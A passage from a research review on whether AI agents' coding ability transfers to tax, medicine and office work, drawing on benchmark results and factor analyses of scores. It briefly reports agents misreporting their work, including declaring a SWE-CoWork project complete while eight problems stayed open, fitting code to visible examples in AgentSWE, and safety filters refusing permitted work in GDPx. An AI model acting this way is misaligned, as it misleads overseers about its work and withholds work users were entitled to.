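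Matching tasks by how long they take people wouldn't solve the problem either, since length barely predicts success on the Remote Labor Index. Comparing agents with professionals in each field is better, but the score then depends on how well the professionals do the work. An agent may beat the typical professional more easily in an occupation where people rush their paperwork than in one where they check it carefully.

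These mixed results show at most that agents in the same harness often do better at work close to programming than at work far from it, as they did at Epoch AI. There are clear exceptions, and the size of the gap depends on who wrote the tasks.

### Diagnosis, where the answer is known

Medicine is very different from programming, but a diagnosis can be checked against a known answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores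 were 80% and 47%.

Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on the hardest cases, and some of the journal's published cases may have been in a model's pretraining data. Still, the result strongly suggests that agents' skill extends beyond software, because diagnosis requires choosing a series of actions on incomplete information, and the system did this better than the physicians.

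The healthcare tasks in DAYJOB show what this leaves out. In one, a clinician asks an agent to review the lab results of a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis, before the clinician sends the patient home with the steroid prednisone. The clinician doesn't ask for a diagnosis. But the patient's file mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, and the examination notes omit the checks that help distinguish Bell's palsy from a stroke. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis and recommend an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes, because the patient may have a torn artery in the neck.

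GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and judged it reasonable to prescribe the prednisone and discharge the patient. It had the relevant medical knowledge but didn't act on it. An agent built on a Grok model was given the same file and recommended holding the patient for emergency evaluation and imaging of the blood vessels. The two models might have scored the same on a benchmark that tested whether they could name the possible causes of the symptoms.

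### A missed tax deadline

Agents fail in similar ways at tax work, even though tax rules are explicit and the arithmetic is easy to check. In October 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) announcement introduced a tax version of the benchmark, with 50 assignments written by tax professionals and a median of 30 files in each. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard puts GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. Opus 5.5 passed about 24% of healthcare and finance attempts, under a stricter standard. The lower tax scores could mean either that tax work is harder for agents or that Surge AI's experts wrote harder assignments.

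In one assignment, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly worked out that Anna would meet this requirement on either date.

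A tax adviser would also have told her when the exclusion runs out. If she sells at the end of August 2027, the five-year period begins at the end of August 2022, and she lived in the condo for exactly two years of it. If she sells a month later, she falls a month short of two years and no longer qualifies. Sales often fall through, and a client who knows only that both her dates are fine may postpone the second without realising she could lose the exclusion. Opus 5.5 identified the deadline in all five attempts, and Astra in none.

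Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be luck. Astra could apply the rule, since it checked both dates against it, and finding the deadline takes only one more step of the same calculation. But it did not tend to look for other information the client would want. Opus 5.5 did, at least in this case, so the failure isn't common to all current agents. Opus 5.5 still failed more than 90% of its attempts across the benchmark.

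Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it benefits when a test shows a large gap that more expert data might close. It also chose which failures to publicise. But outsiders can check much of its work, because it has released all the healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks, with their rubrics.

Misunderstandings were also the main problem in Agents' Last Exam, by Sun and colleagues, who have no such commercial interest in tax or healthcare data. They sorted the failures of one agent, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, by cause. In about three-quarters, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, rather than carried out a good plan badly. It often improvised a script where an expert would have used software made for the field. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents mainly lack knowledge of the field. Anna's case and the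 suspected Bell's palsy suggest that some agents fail even when they have the knowledge, because they aren't asked to use it.

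## Is the gap due to the field or to how messy the work is?

Agents may look better at software than at tax or medicine simply because the software tests are complete and self-contained while the others are messy. The tax client with a condo to sell and the clinician with the suspected stroke patient both left the most important question out of their requests, an omission that is rare in coding benchmarks. If this explains the gap, programming and tax jobs should be about equally hard for an agent when the requests are equally complete and the necessary information is equally easy to find. Comparing well-specified software tasks with messy legal ones would then show a large gap even if every skill had transferred.

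### What makes work messy

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains once a worker has a clear objective, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get them. In the paper's example, after two companies merge, a human resources employee must work out some colleagues' official start dates. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant and a benefits administrator. Some of these sources conflict, some information is confidential, and there is a deadline.

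Messiness is a little broader, since it also covers work that has no clear test and work whose mistakes show up later. Each part of it can occur in any field:

| Part | In software | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | A request for an "export" button doesn't name a file format | A client asks for a tax return and forgets to mention a second home |
| Conflicting sources | A design document describes a plan the team has dropped | The handbook and the merger agreement imply different start dates |
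| Other people | Only the security team can approve a change | Only the benefits administrator has the old records |
| No clear test | The code should be easy to maintain | The memo should persuade the board |
| Later consequences | A quick fix makes the next change harder | A badly worded clause matters only if there is a dispute |

Real programming is often messy too. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) notes that developers' first instructions to a coding agent are often brief, incomplete or vague, whereas a benchmark usually describes the whole problem. Most benchmarks also grade a program only once, so they can easily miss problems that appear later. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents had to keep extending their own code, and quality problems accumulated from one change to the next.

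Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six organisational conditions, including scattered information, divided authority and circumstances that change during the work. Only 118 (23%) claimed to test any of them, and almost none involved work with colleagues. Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written tasks, so the company could profit from demand for messier tests.

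### METR's messiness scores

METR tested part of the messiness explanation in its original 2025 paper on time horizons by scoring its longer tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, such as whether the environment changes by itself and whether a single mistake can ruin the result. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. If that holds for work in general, agents will take longer to reach a given level of performance on messy work but will keep improving at it.

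The tasks METR compared were all fairly tidy, though. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, while METR put a job such as writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. None of the tasks involved dealing with anyone else. The similar growth rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast agents are improving at work that would score 10 or more.

METR also ran a small experiment on context, the background knowledge that experienced employees have and outsiders lack. It had both maintainers and outside contractors fix five real issues from one of its own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI agents' success rates on these issues were consistent with METR's other results only when task length was measured by the contractors' times.

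By that measure, an agent with a two-hour time horizon could be expected to succeed half the time only on jobs that take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, but the experiment shows how an agent can seem far less capable inside an organisation than on a benchmark, even when all the work is programming.

### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) is the most detailed test of messy software work so far. It contains 101 assignments, each based on a different open-source project, across 11 programming languages. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues and has to find out what to build before building it.

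The agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the requirements are typically spread over six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours to collect them, write and test the code, and report what it has done. The jobs would be large even with perfect instructions, because the reference solutions typically add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

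A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the agent's colleagues. Antipov (2026) reports in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* that some documents describe designs the company rejected long ago, and others contradict the chats. A colleague may know only some of the requirements, send the agent to someone else or ask it to wait.

Hidden tests then grade the code. To complete an assignment, the agent must pass every test of the new behaviour without breaking anything that worked before. Of the 11 models tested, only two completed more than one assignment:

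| Model | New-behaviour tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

This is weaker evidence for the messiness explanation than it first seems. Astra does score 74.1% on DeepSWE, where the requests are much more complete. But Lei and colleagues also gave Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, so that neither had to ask questions. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both models, but they completed the same number of assignments as before.

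Astra failed about 37% of tests when it had to discover the requirements and about 21% when it had them all, so missing information explains less than half of its failed tests. The very low completion rate seems to come mainly from the size of the assignments and the rule that every test must pass. With so few completed assignments, a real improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but the result rules out the idea that a better brief would let these agents finish most of the work.

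Lei and colleagues then traced individual requirements through Opus 5.5's runs. The agent sent 93% of its first questions to the person responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that Lei and colleagues could link to a requirement, 56% concerned something the agent had learned but not implemented correctly. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. In one project, it declared the work complete while its own notes still listed eight open problems.

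SWE-CoWork suggests that agents don't reliably show good habits even in software once a project is large enough. Coding benchmarks with a complete request and a quick test would hardly reveal this problem. It is also a simpler explanation for the similar failures that Yuan and colleagues saw in OSWorld 2.0, which had seemed to suggest that good habits from software hadn't transferred.

The study didn't compare Terra's behaviour in the simulation with that of real colleagues, who might volunteer a missing detail or notice that the agent had gone quiet. The detailed analysis covers only Opus 5.5, and another model, Astra, classified its behaviour.

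### Other controlled comparisons

Missing tests can cause as much trouble as missing requirements. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or modified other agents for a client using example cases, and graders tested the results on cases the coding agents hadn't seen. The best averages were 19.1 points for creating an agent and 31.6 for editing one. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems scoring above 90 points on the visible examples averaged only 9.9 on the unseen tests. The coding agents had often fitted their work to the examples instead of the client's requirement. This was ordinary software work that lacked only visible tests that covered what the client wanted.

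Outside software, Microsoft varied how many tasks agents had to manage at once. *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that leading computer-using agents completed 16.7% of their tasks under a light load but only 8.7% under a heavy one. The type of work stayed the same, so the drop can't be due to the field. A benchmark that gives agents one task at a time would not measure this drop.

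Still, some agents can handle messy conditions. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each in a company with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. The agent has to keep up with routine duties and respond to new events while it runs a project that involves several departments and includes work only its colleagues can do. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

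Fable 5.2's score is surprisingly high for such a strict scoring rule. This is probably partly because the individual duties are technically simple, unlike writing 3,000 lines of code, and partly because each company has a handbook of procedures, so the agent doesn't have to guess what good work looks like. The large differences between models suggest that models can learn to coordinate with people, but the result doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 learned this from software or from practice on office work.

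### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has data on real work by its own staff, which avoids the problems of simulated colleagues. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) analysed how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

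Agents therefore did far better at monitoring for problems than at one of the most demanding kinds of programming, in the same company and over the same period. The idea that agents are good at software and bad at everything else doesn't easily explain this. Messiness is a plausible cause, because serving code has to work with specialised hardware and other teams' systems, and some faults appear only under heavy use. But the serving tasks may also have been longer or technically harder, and the two percentages aren't matched for task length.

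At OpenAI, agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from choosing more suitable tasks. Success without help is also a demanding standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier update, notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

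### Tidy and messy work compared

The table below uses results from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 where possible, so that differences between models don't distort the comparison. The percentages are shares of tasks completed, except for the browser office tasks, which are scored with partial credit.

| | Software | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | DeepSWE: Astra 74.1% | Browser office tasks: Astra 98%<br>Agents' Last Exam: Astra 42.6% |
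| Messy | SWE-CoWork: Astra 7.9%, Opus 5.5 6.9% | DAYJOB tax: Astra 4.8%, Opus 5.5 9.2%<br>DAYJOB healthcare: Opus 5.5 24.7%<br>ORGWorld: Fable 5.2 69.6% |

OpenAI's figures don't fit neatly into any cell, because monitoring a training run is partly software work and nobody has rated either task for messiness.

When the work is messy, the agents do no better at software than at other work. Astra does about as badly at SWE-CoWork as at tax, and Opus 5.5 completes more of the healthcare assignments than of the software ones. Partial scores are also similar. Astra passed 62.9% of the new-behaviour tests in SWE-CoWork and met 65% of the criteria in the Epoch Automation Reports, which include some coding tasks.

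Agents in both fields also tend to get most of a job right without finishing it. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from the payments company Stripe on which coding agents averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of attempts passed every required check. On *ClawMark*, a test of office work that runs over several simulated days, the best weighted score was 75.8 and the best completion rate was 20.0%. Agents did worse on ClawMark after the first change they hadn't made themselves.

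On tidy work, software looks much easier than the professional projects in Agents' Last Exam but harder than the office tasks. The office tasks are short and need little expertise, so Agents' Last Exam is the better comparison for DeepSWE. Astra scores about 30 points lower on it than on DeepSWE. The field itself seems to contribute to this gap, because agents often lacked the specialist knowledge the projects required, but the tests may also differ in difficulty.

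Messiness therefore explains part of the apparent gap, especially when comparing a tidy coding benchmark with a professional's everyday work, but it can't explain all of it. The fall from 74.1% to 7.9% within software doesn't measure the effect of messiness alone, because SWE-CoWork's assignments are also very large and Astra completed no more of them when given full instructions.

Evidence is weakest for tidy work outside software, because there is no set of long jobs with complete instructions that are as hard as the coding tasks. Researchers could fill this hole by repeating SWE-CoWork's second experiment in other fields. For example, they could give an agent DAYJOB tax assignments twice, once with the usual short request and once with every requirement spelled out. If the pass rate rose from about 5% to near the coding scores, messiness would be the main obstacle. If it rose only a little,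 the agent would be struggling with the tax work itself.

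## Do models that code better also do better elsewhere?

Nobody has built coding and tax benchmarks of equal difficulty, so comparing an agent's scores on the two reveals little about which work it does better. Researchers can still check whether the models that score highest on coding also score highest on tax, because a hard test lowers every model's score without necessarily changing their order. The answer is clearly yes when the comparison includes both old and new models, but much less clear for competing models released at about the same time.

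### Reducing many scores to one ability

The simplest statistical description of benchmark scores assumes that each model has one general ability:

score = benchmark difficulty + loading × general ability + remainder

The difficulty term is the score a model of average ability gets, so it is lower on harder benchmarks. The loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The remainder is whatever general ability doesn't explain, such as special skills and luck.

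Suppose an average model scores 50 on a coding test with a loading of 20, and 40 on an office test with a loading of 15. A model one unit above average in general ability should then score 70 and 55. If it actually scores 76 and 50, the remainders are +6 and −5, so it is better at coding and worse at office work than expected.

Researchers can't observe general ability directly, so they infer it from benchmark scores. A common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, called the first component. If models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, the first component accounts for most of the variance (the total spread in the scores) and all its weights are positive. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Even random numbers have a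 largest component, so researchers usually run PCA on random tables of the same size and ignore any component of the real scores that is no larger than those from the random tables.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same idea with a curve in place of a straight line, because a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

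Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares this to grading students who took different exams. A statistical model estimates every AI model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope (how steeply scores rise with capability). It uses only the benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and one at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five extra points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

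### How much one ability explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. The third mainly reflected programming, perhaps because the sample included models trained specially on code.

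Ruan and colleagues used these components to predict how well models would do as agents. They accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. This was an early sign that models that code better also tend to do better as agents. But it only shows which scores are useful for forecasting, not what would happen if a developer trained a model on more code.

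Later studies have also found one dominant component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, found that it explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covered 19 models and five benchmarks, put the figure at 90%. Two tests can still be weakly correlated when one component dominates. In the second study, scores on the coding test HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that was not among the five benchmarks. Some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models, so this one may be a fluke.

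Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed the data behind the organisation's index and found that the first component explained about half the variance. This common component was weaker than in the other studies, probably because the data included games, vision tests and agent tasks. Coding tests were typical of the whole set. Aider polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, had a weight of 0.29 on this component and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23, compared with 0.30 for graduate-level science questions.

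The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| TheAgentCompany | Jobs in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
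| VPCT | Vision | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores highly on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than you would expect from its general ability. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

The same analysis describes two worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced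 mathematics.

But Claudiness also shows that models from a company focused on coding were unusually good at office and desktop tasks. Either transfer from coding or direct training on those tasks could explain this.

The gap in mathematics has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index in mathematics, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. They still scored above their general index in software. A model family's relative strengths can therefore change within a few generations, probably as its developer's priorities change.

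### Analyses that include office work

These studies used few tests of professional work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve benchmarks. Four tested professional or agent work, including GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals, and a test in which an agent handles banking requests. The other eight covered knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. The scores came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot, in which 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve.

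The first component explained 79.4% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks, or 9.5 benchmarks' worth. The second explained 0.9 benchmarks' worth, less than the 1.6 that random data can produce. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, office work therefore did not count as a separate ability.

Zhu also removed the part of each score that rose with release date and tried splitting what remained into three factors. The table gives some of the loadings on two of these factors. Loadings can exceed 1 because the factors are correlated.

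| Benchmark | Kind of task | Agent factor | Academic factor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 1.01 | −0.12 |
| GDPval | Professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Command-line work | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking requests | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Here, software tasks split into two groups, with command-line work alongside office work and scientific programming alongside science questions. We would expect this split if models had a skill at acting over many steps that applies to both command-line and office work.

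This result is only a hint, though. Tests against random data don't support using three factors, and GDPval's loading could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on the agent factor, so that factor isn't purely about taking actions. Developers could also have produced the pattern by training the same models on both terminal and office tasks.

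Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, covered far more kinds of agent work. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses. One shared factor again explained most of the variation. They also chose twelve of the benchmarks, and each of the other 42 ranked the models similarly to at least one of those twelve, with a rank correlation of 0.7 or more.

Scores on other benchmarks largely predicted scores on BigCodeBench, a difficult coding test, but not on FinanceAgent, a test of financial work, or LabBench, a biology test. So coding seems close to what most benchmarks measure, while some specialist work does not. But only eight models were compared, and their abilities ranged so widely, from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, that the benchmarks were almost certain to rank them in a broadly similar order.

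The same experiment helps show how much harnesses distort such comparisons. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues found that the spread between the best and worst models was about five times the spread between harnesses.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 can mislead

An invented example shows how coding can predict office work almost perfectly and still be a bad way to choose an office agent. Two models come out on each of three dates:

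| Release | Model | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | A | 20 | 15 |
| First | B | 25 | 10 |
| Second | C | 50 | 45 |
| Second | D | 55 | 40 |
| Third | E | 80 | 75 |
| Third | F | 85 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and office scores is 0.98, and a straight line fitted to the scores predicts every office score to within six points. But on every date, the model with the higher coding score has the lower office score, so anyone choosing between E and F by coding score would pick the weaker model for office work.

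PCA doesn't reveal this problem. In this example, the first component is the sum of the two scores and explains 99% of the variance. Both models have the same sum on each date (35, then 95, then 155), so they look equally able by this measure, and all of the difference between them is in the remaining 1%.

The solution is to compare each model with others from the same date. On the first date, the average score is 22.5 for coding and 12.5 for office work, so A is 2.5 points below average at coding and 2.5 above at office work, and B is the opposite. After subtracting each date's averages from its models' scores, the correlation across all dates is −1.

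Real data have a much milder form of the same weakness. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. This suggests that coding scores predict other scores almost as well as they predict each other, but Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any test that a 2025 model can attempt will rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

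In Zhu's three-factor analysis, release date accounted for about half the variation in the dominant factor. Removing the trend over time reduced that factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With only one configuration per model, removing the trend reduced the share from 90.2% to about 66%.

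One general factor remained dominant even after this correction, unlike in the invented example. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and the small models tend to be worse at everything. A coding score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones released around the same time, but it is hardest to use when choosing between the best models of two or three companies.

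### Leading models of the same period

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for software and mathematics. Each version keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark but re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that domain alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). A software index of 167 means a model does as well on software tests as a typical model with a general index of 167. Because Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same pace as the general index, readers can use them to tell whether a model is unusually good at software, but not whether models are improving faster at software than at mathematics.

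Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it on software. Astra's mathematics index of 170 was a record, which helps explain the difference. But Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the two models the same score on its own index, and OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering, so which model codes better depends on the tests used.

GDPx, the benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, allows a broader comparison. Kan, Megalaa and Patel launched it in November 2026 for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, with tasks from 14 specialist companies (*GDPx*, 2026). The tasks are so hard that the highest score at launch, from Claude Opus 5.5, was 12.0%.

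By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Since Kan and colleagues also called the new leader bad at software engineering, its advantage must have come from other domains. There are three reasons not to read too much into this:

- Each domain has fewer than 19 tasks on average. If a model passes 19% of 19 tasks, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.
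- Both models' safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), so the overall scores partly measure refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra still led when Kan and colleagues left out those domains and gave partial credit in law and finance.
- Quantitative trading, chip design and cybersecurity can all involve a lot of programming. A model that leads on GDPx hasn't necessarily shown that it is good at work far from software.

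Models ranked by coding score can place in the same order on one kind of work and in the opposite order on another. The table combines Cognition's FrontierCode scores from October, the launch scores from SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, and results from Surge AI's test of how well models read professional charts, such as survival curves and contour maps.

| Model | FrontierCode | GDPx | Chart reading |
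|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 12.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 9.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 7.3% | 71.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on FrontierCode and GDPx, but in the reverse order on chart reading. Argon is 19 points behind Opus 5.5 at coding but 5 points ahead at reading charts. Similarly, Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Epoch AI's software index but scored only 46.2% on charts. Chart reading depends on vision, which text-based coding doesn't exercise, so it should be one of the skills that coding scores predict least well.

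Even successive models from one company can improve at office work without improving much at coding. Astra barely improved on its predecessor on DeepSWE, a coding test, but gained about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

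### What a coding score can predict

A model's coding score is a good indicator of which generation it belongs to, and therefore of roughly how well it does other work. It is much less useful for ranking current models against each other, especially at work that depends on vision or specialist knowledge.

In Zhu's forecasts, release timing and model size alone accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on the four benchmarks of professional and agent work, while a model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77%. The 77% figure overstates what coding scores alone could predict, because those eleven always included the other three benchmarks of professional and agent work. Some forecasts were also far off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, did much worse on GDPval than forecast from its other scores.

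Neither kind of prediction is evidence of causal transfer, since better pretraining and RL in many domains can raise all of a new generation's scores together. Correcting for release date doesn't solve this, because if training on coding had made each generation better at office work, the correction would remove that improvement along with everything else that changed over time.

Rankings of rival companies' models are also poor evidence of transfer, because they depend on what each company chose to train. Suppose two companies start with identical models that score 50 at coding and 40 at office work, and the transfer ratio is 0.25 in both directions. The first company trains its model on code, which raises its coding score by 20 points to 70 and its office score by 5 points to 45. The second trains its model on office work, which raises its office score by 20 points to 60 and its coding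 score by 5 points to 55. The first model is now better at coding but worse at office work, even though skill transferred in both cases.

Now suppose that nothing transfers, but the first company spends heavily on both kinds of training and its model scores 70 on coding and 60 on office work, while the second spends little and its model scores 55 and 45. The model that is better at coding is also better at office work. A leaderboard can therefore rank models differently on the two kinds of work even when gains transfer, and in the same order even when they don't. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that trains a model on code alone.

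## Does training on software tasks improve agents at other work?

Researchers can test this at either main stage of training. In pretraining, they vary the amount of code in the training data. In reinforcement learning (RL), they train a model only on software tasks and then test it on something else. Training on software tasks has clearly made agents better at other software tasks. The measured gains outside software have mostly been small, and two Chinese developers have reported opposite results.

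### Code in pretraining

Developers include code in pretraining even for models that aren't meant to program. Code made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Many developers believed that training on code improved reasoning in general. *TO CODE, OR NOT TO CODE?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this belief, trained 64 small models from scratch.

In one comparison, six models with 470 million parameters (adjustable numbers) were each trained on 200 billion tokens, and only the share of code differed. With 25% code, scores were 3.4% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4% lower on factual knowledge than with no code. These changes are relative, so a 3.4% gain raises a score of 50 to about 52. With 75% code, reasoning scores held up but knowledge scores fell by 31%, because training data that is mostly code contains fewer facts.

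The order of the training data mattered more. A model trained on code for the first half of its training and mostly text for the second scored 8.8% higher on reasoning, but roughly 14% lower on factual knowledge, than a model trained on the same total amount of data, all of it text.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, using a much larger collection of 10 trillion tokens and a narrower definition of code. They counted only runnable programs without comments or explanations. They kept tutorials, notebooks and other mixtures of code and prose in every version of the data. They then trained models with and without the pure code, replacing it with more of all the other data when they left it out. Pure code made the models better at programming but lowered their overall performance on mathematics benchmarks by about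 14%, mostly because they did worse on hard problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies came partly from the mixed material, in which someone explains a solution step by step.

The text that each study swapped for code may matter as much as its definition of code. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced general text from the web, books and papers with code. Zhao and colleagues removed code and used more of everything else, including mathematics, so their models without code also trained on more mathematics. The 14% is therefore the loss from choosing code over that mixture, and code could still be better for reasoning than an equal amount of ordinary web text.

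If step-by-step explanation is what helps, material other than software can provide it too. Zhao and colleagues also raised the share of highly structured worked mathematics while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Scores on hard mathematics rose substantially, and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code scored better on questions about science and social situations but worse on physical reasoning, perhaps because programs rarely describe physical objects. On several benchmarks, the effect of code reversed between smaller and larger models, so results from small models may not hold for large ones.

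*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines fine-tuning, a later stage in which a pretrained model trains further on a smaller set of examples. The study compares four versions of each of 14 models: one without fine-tuning and three fine-tuned on code, ordinary language or an equal mixture of the two. A version trained on code, alone or in the mixture, scored highest on 64% of ordinary-language tasks. But two of the three fine-tuned versions had trained on code, so if fine-tuning always helped, one of those two would score highest about two-thirds of the time by chance. For mathematics and understanding code, the figure was 86%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

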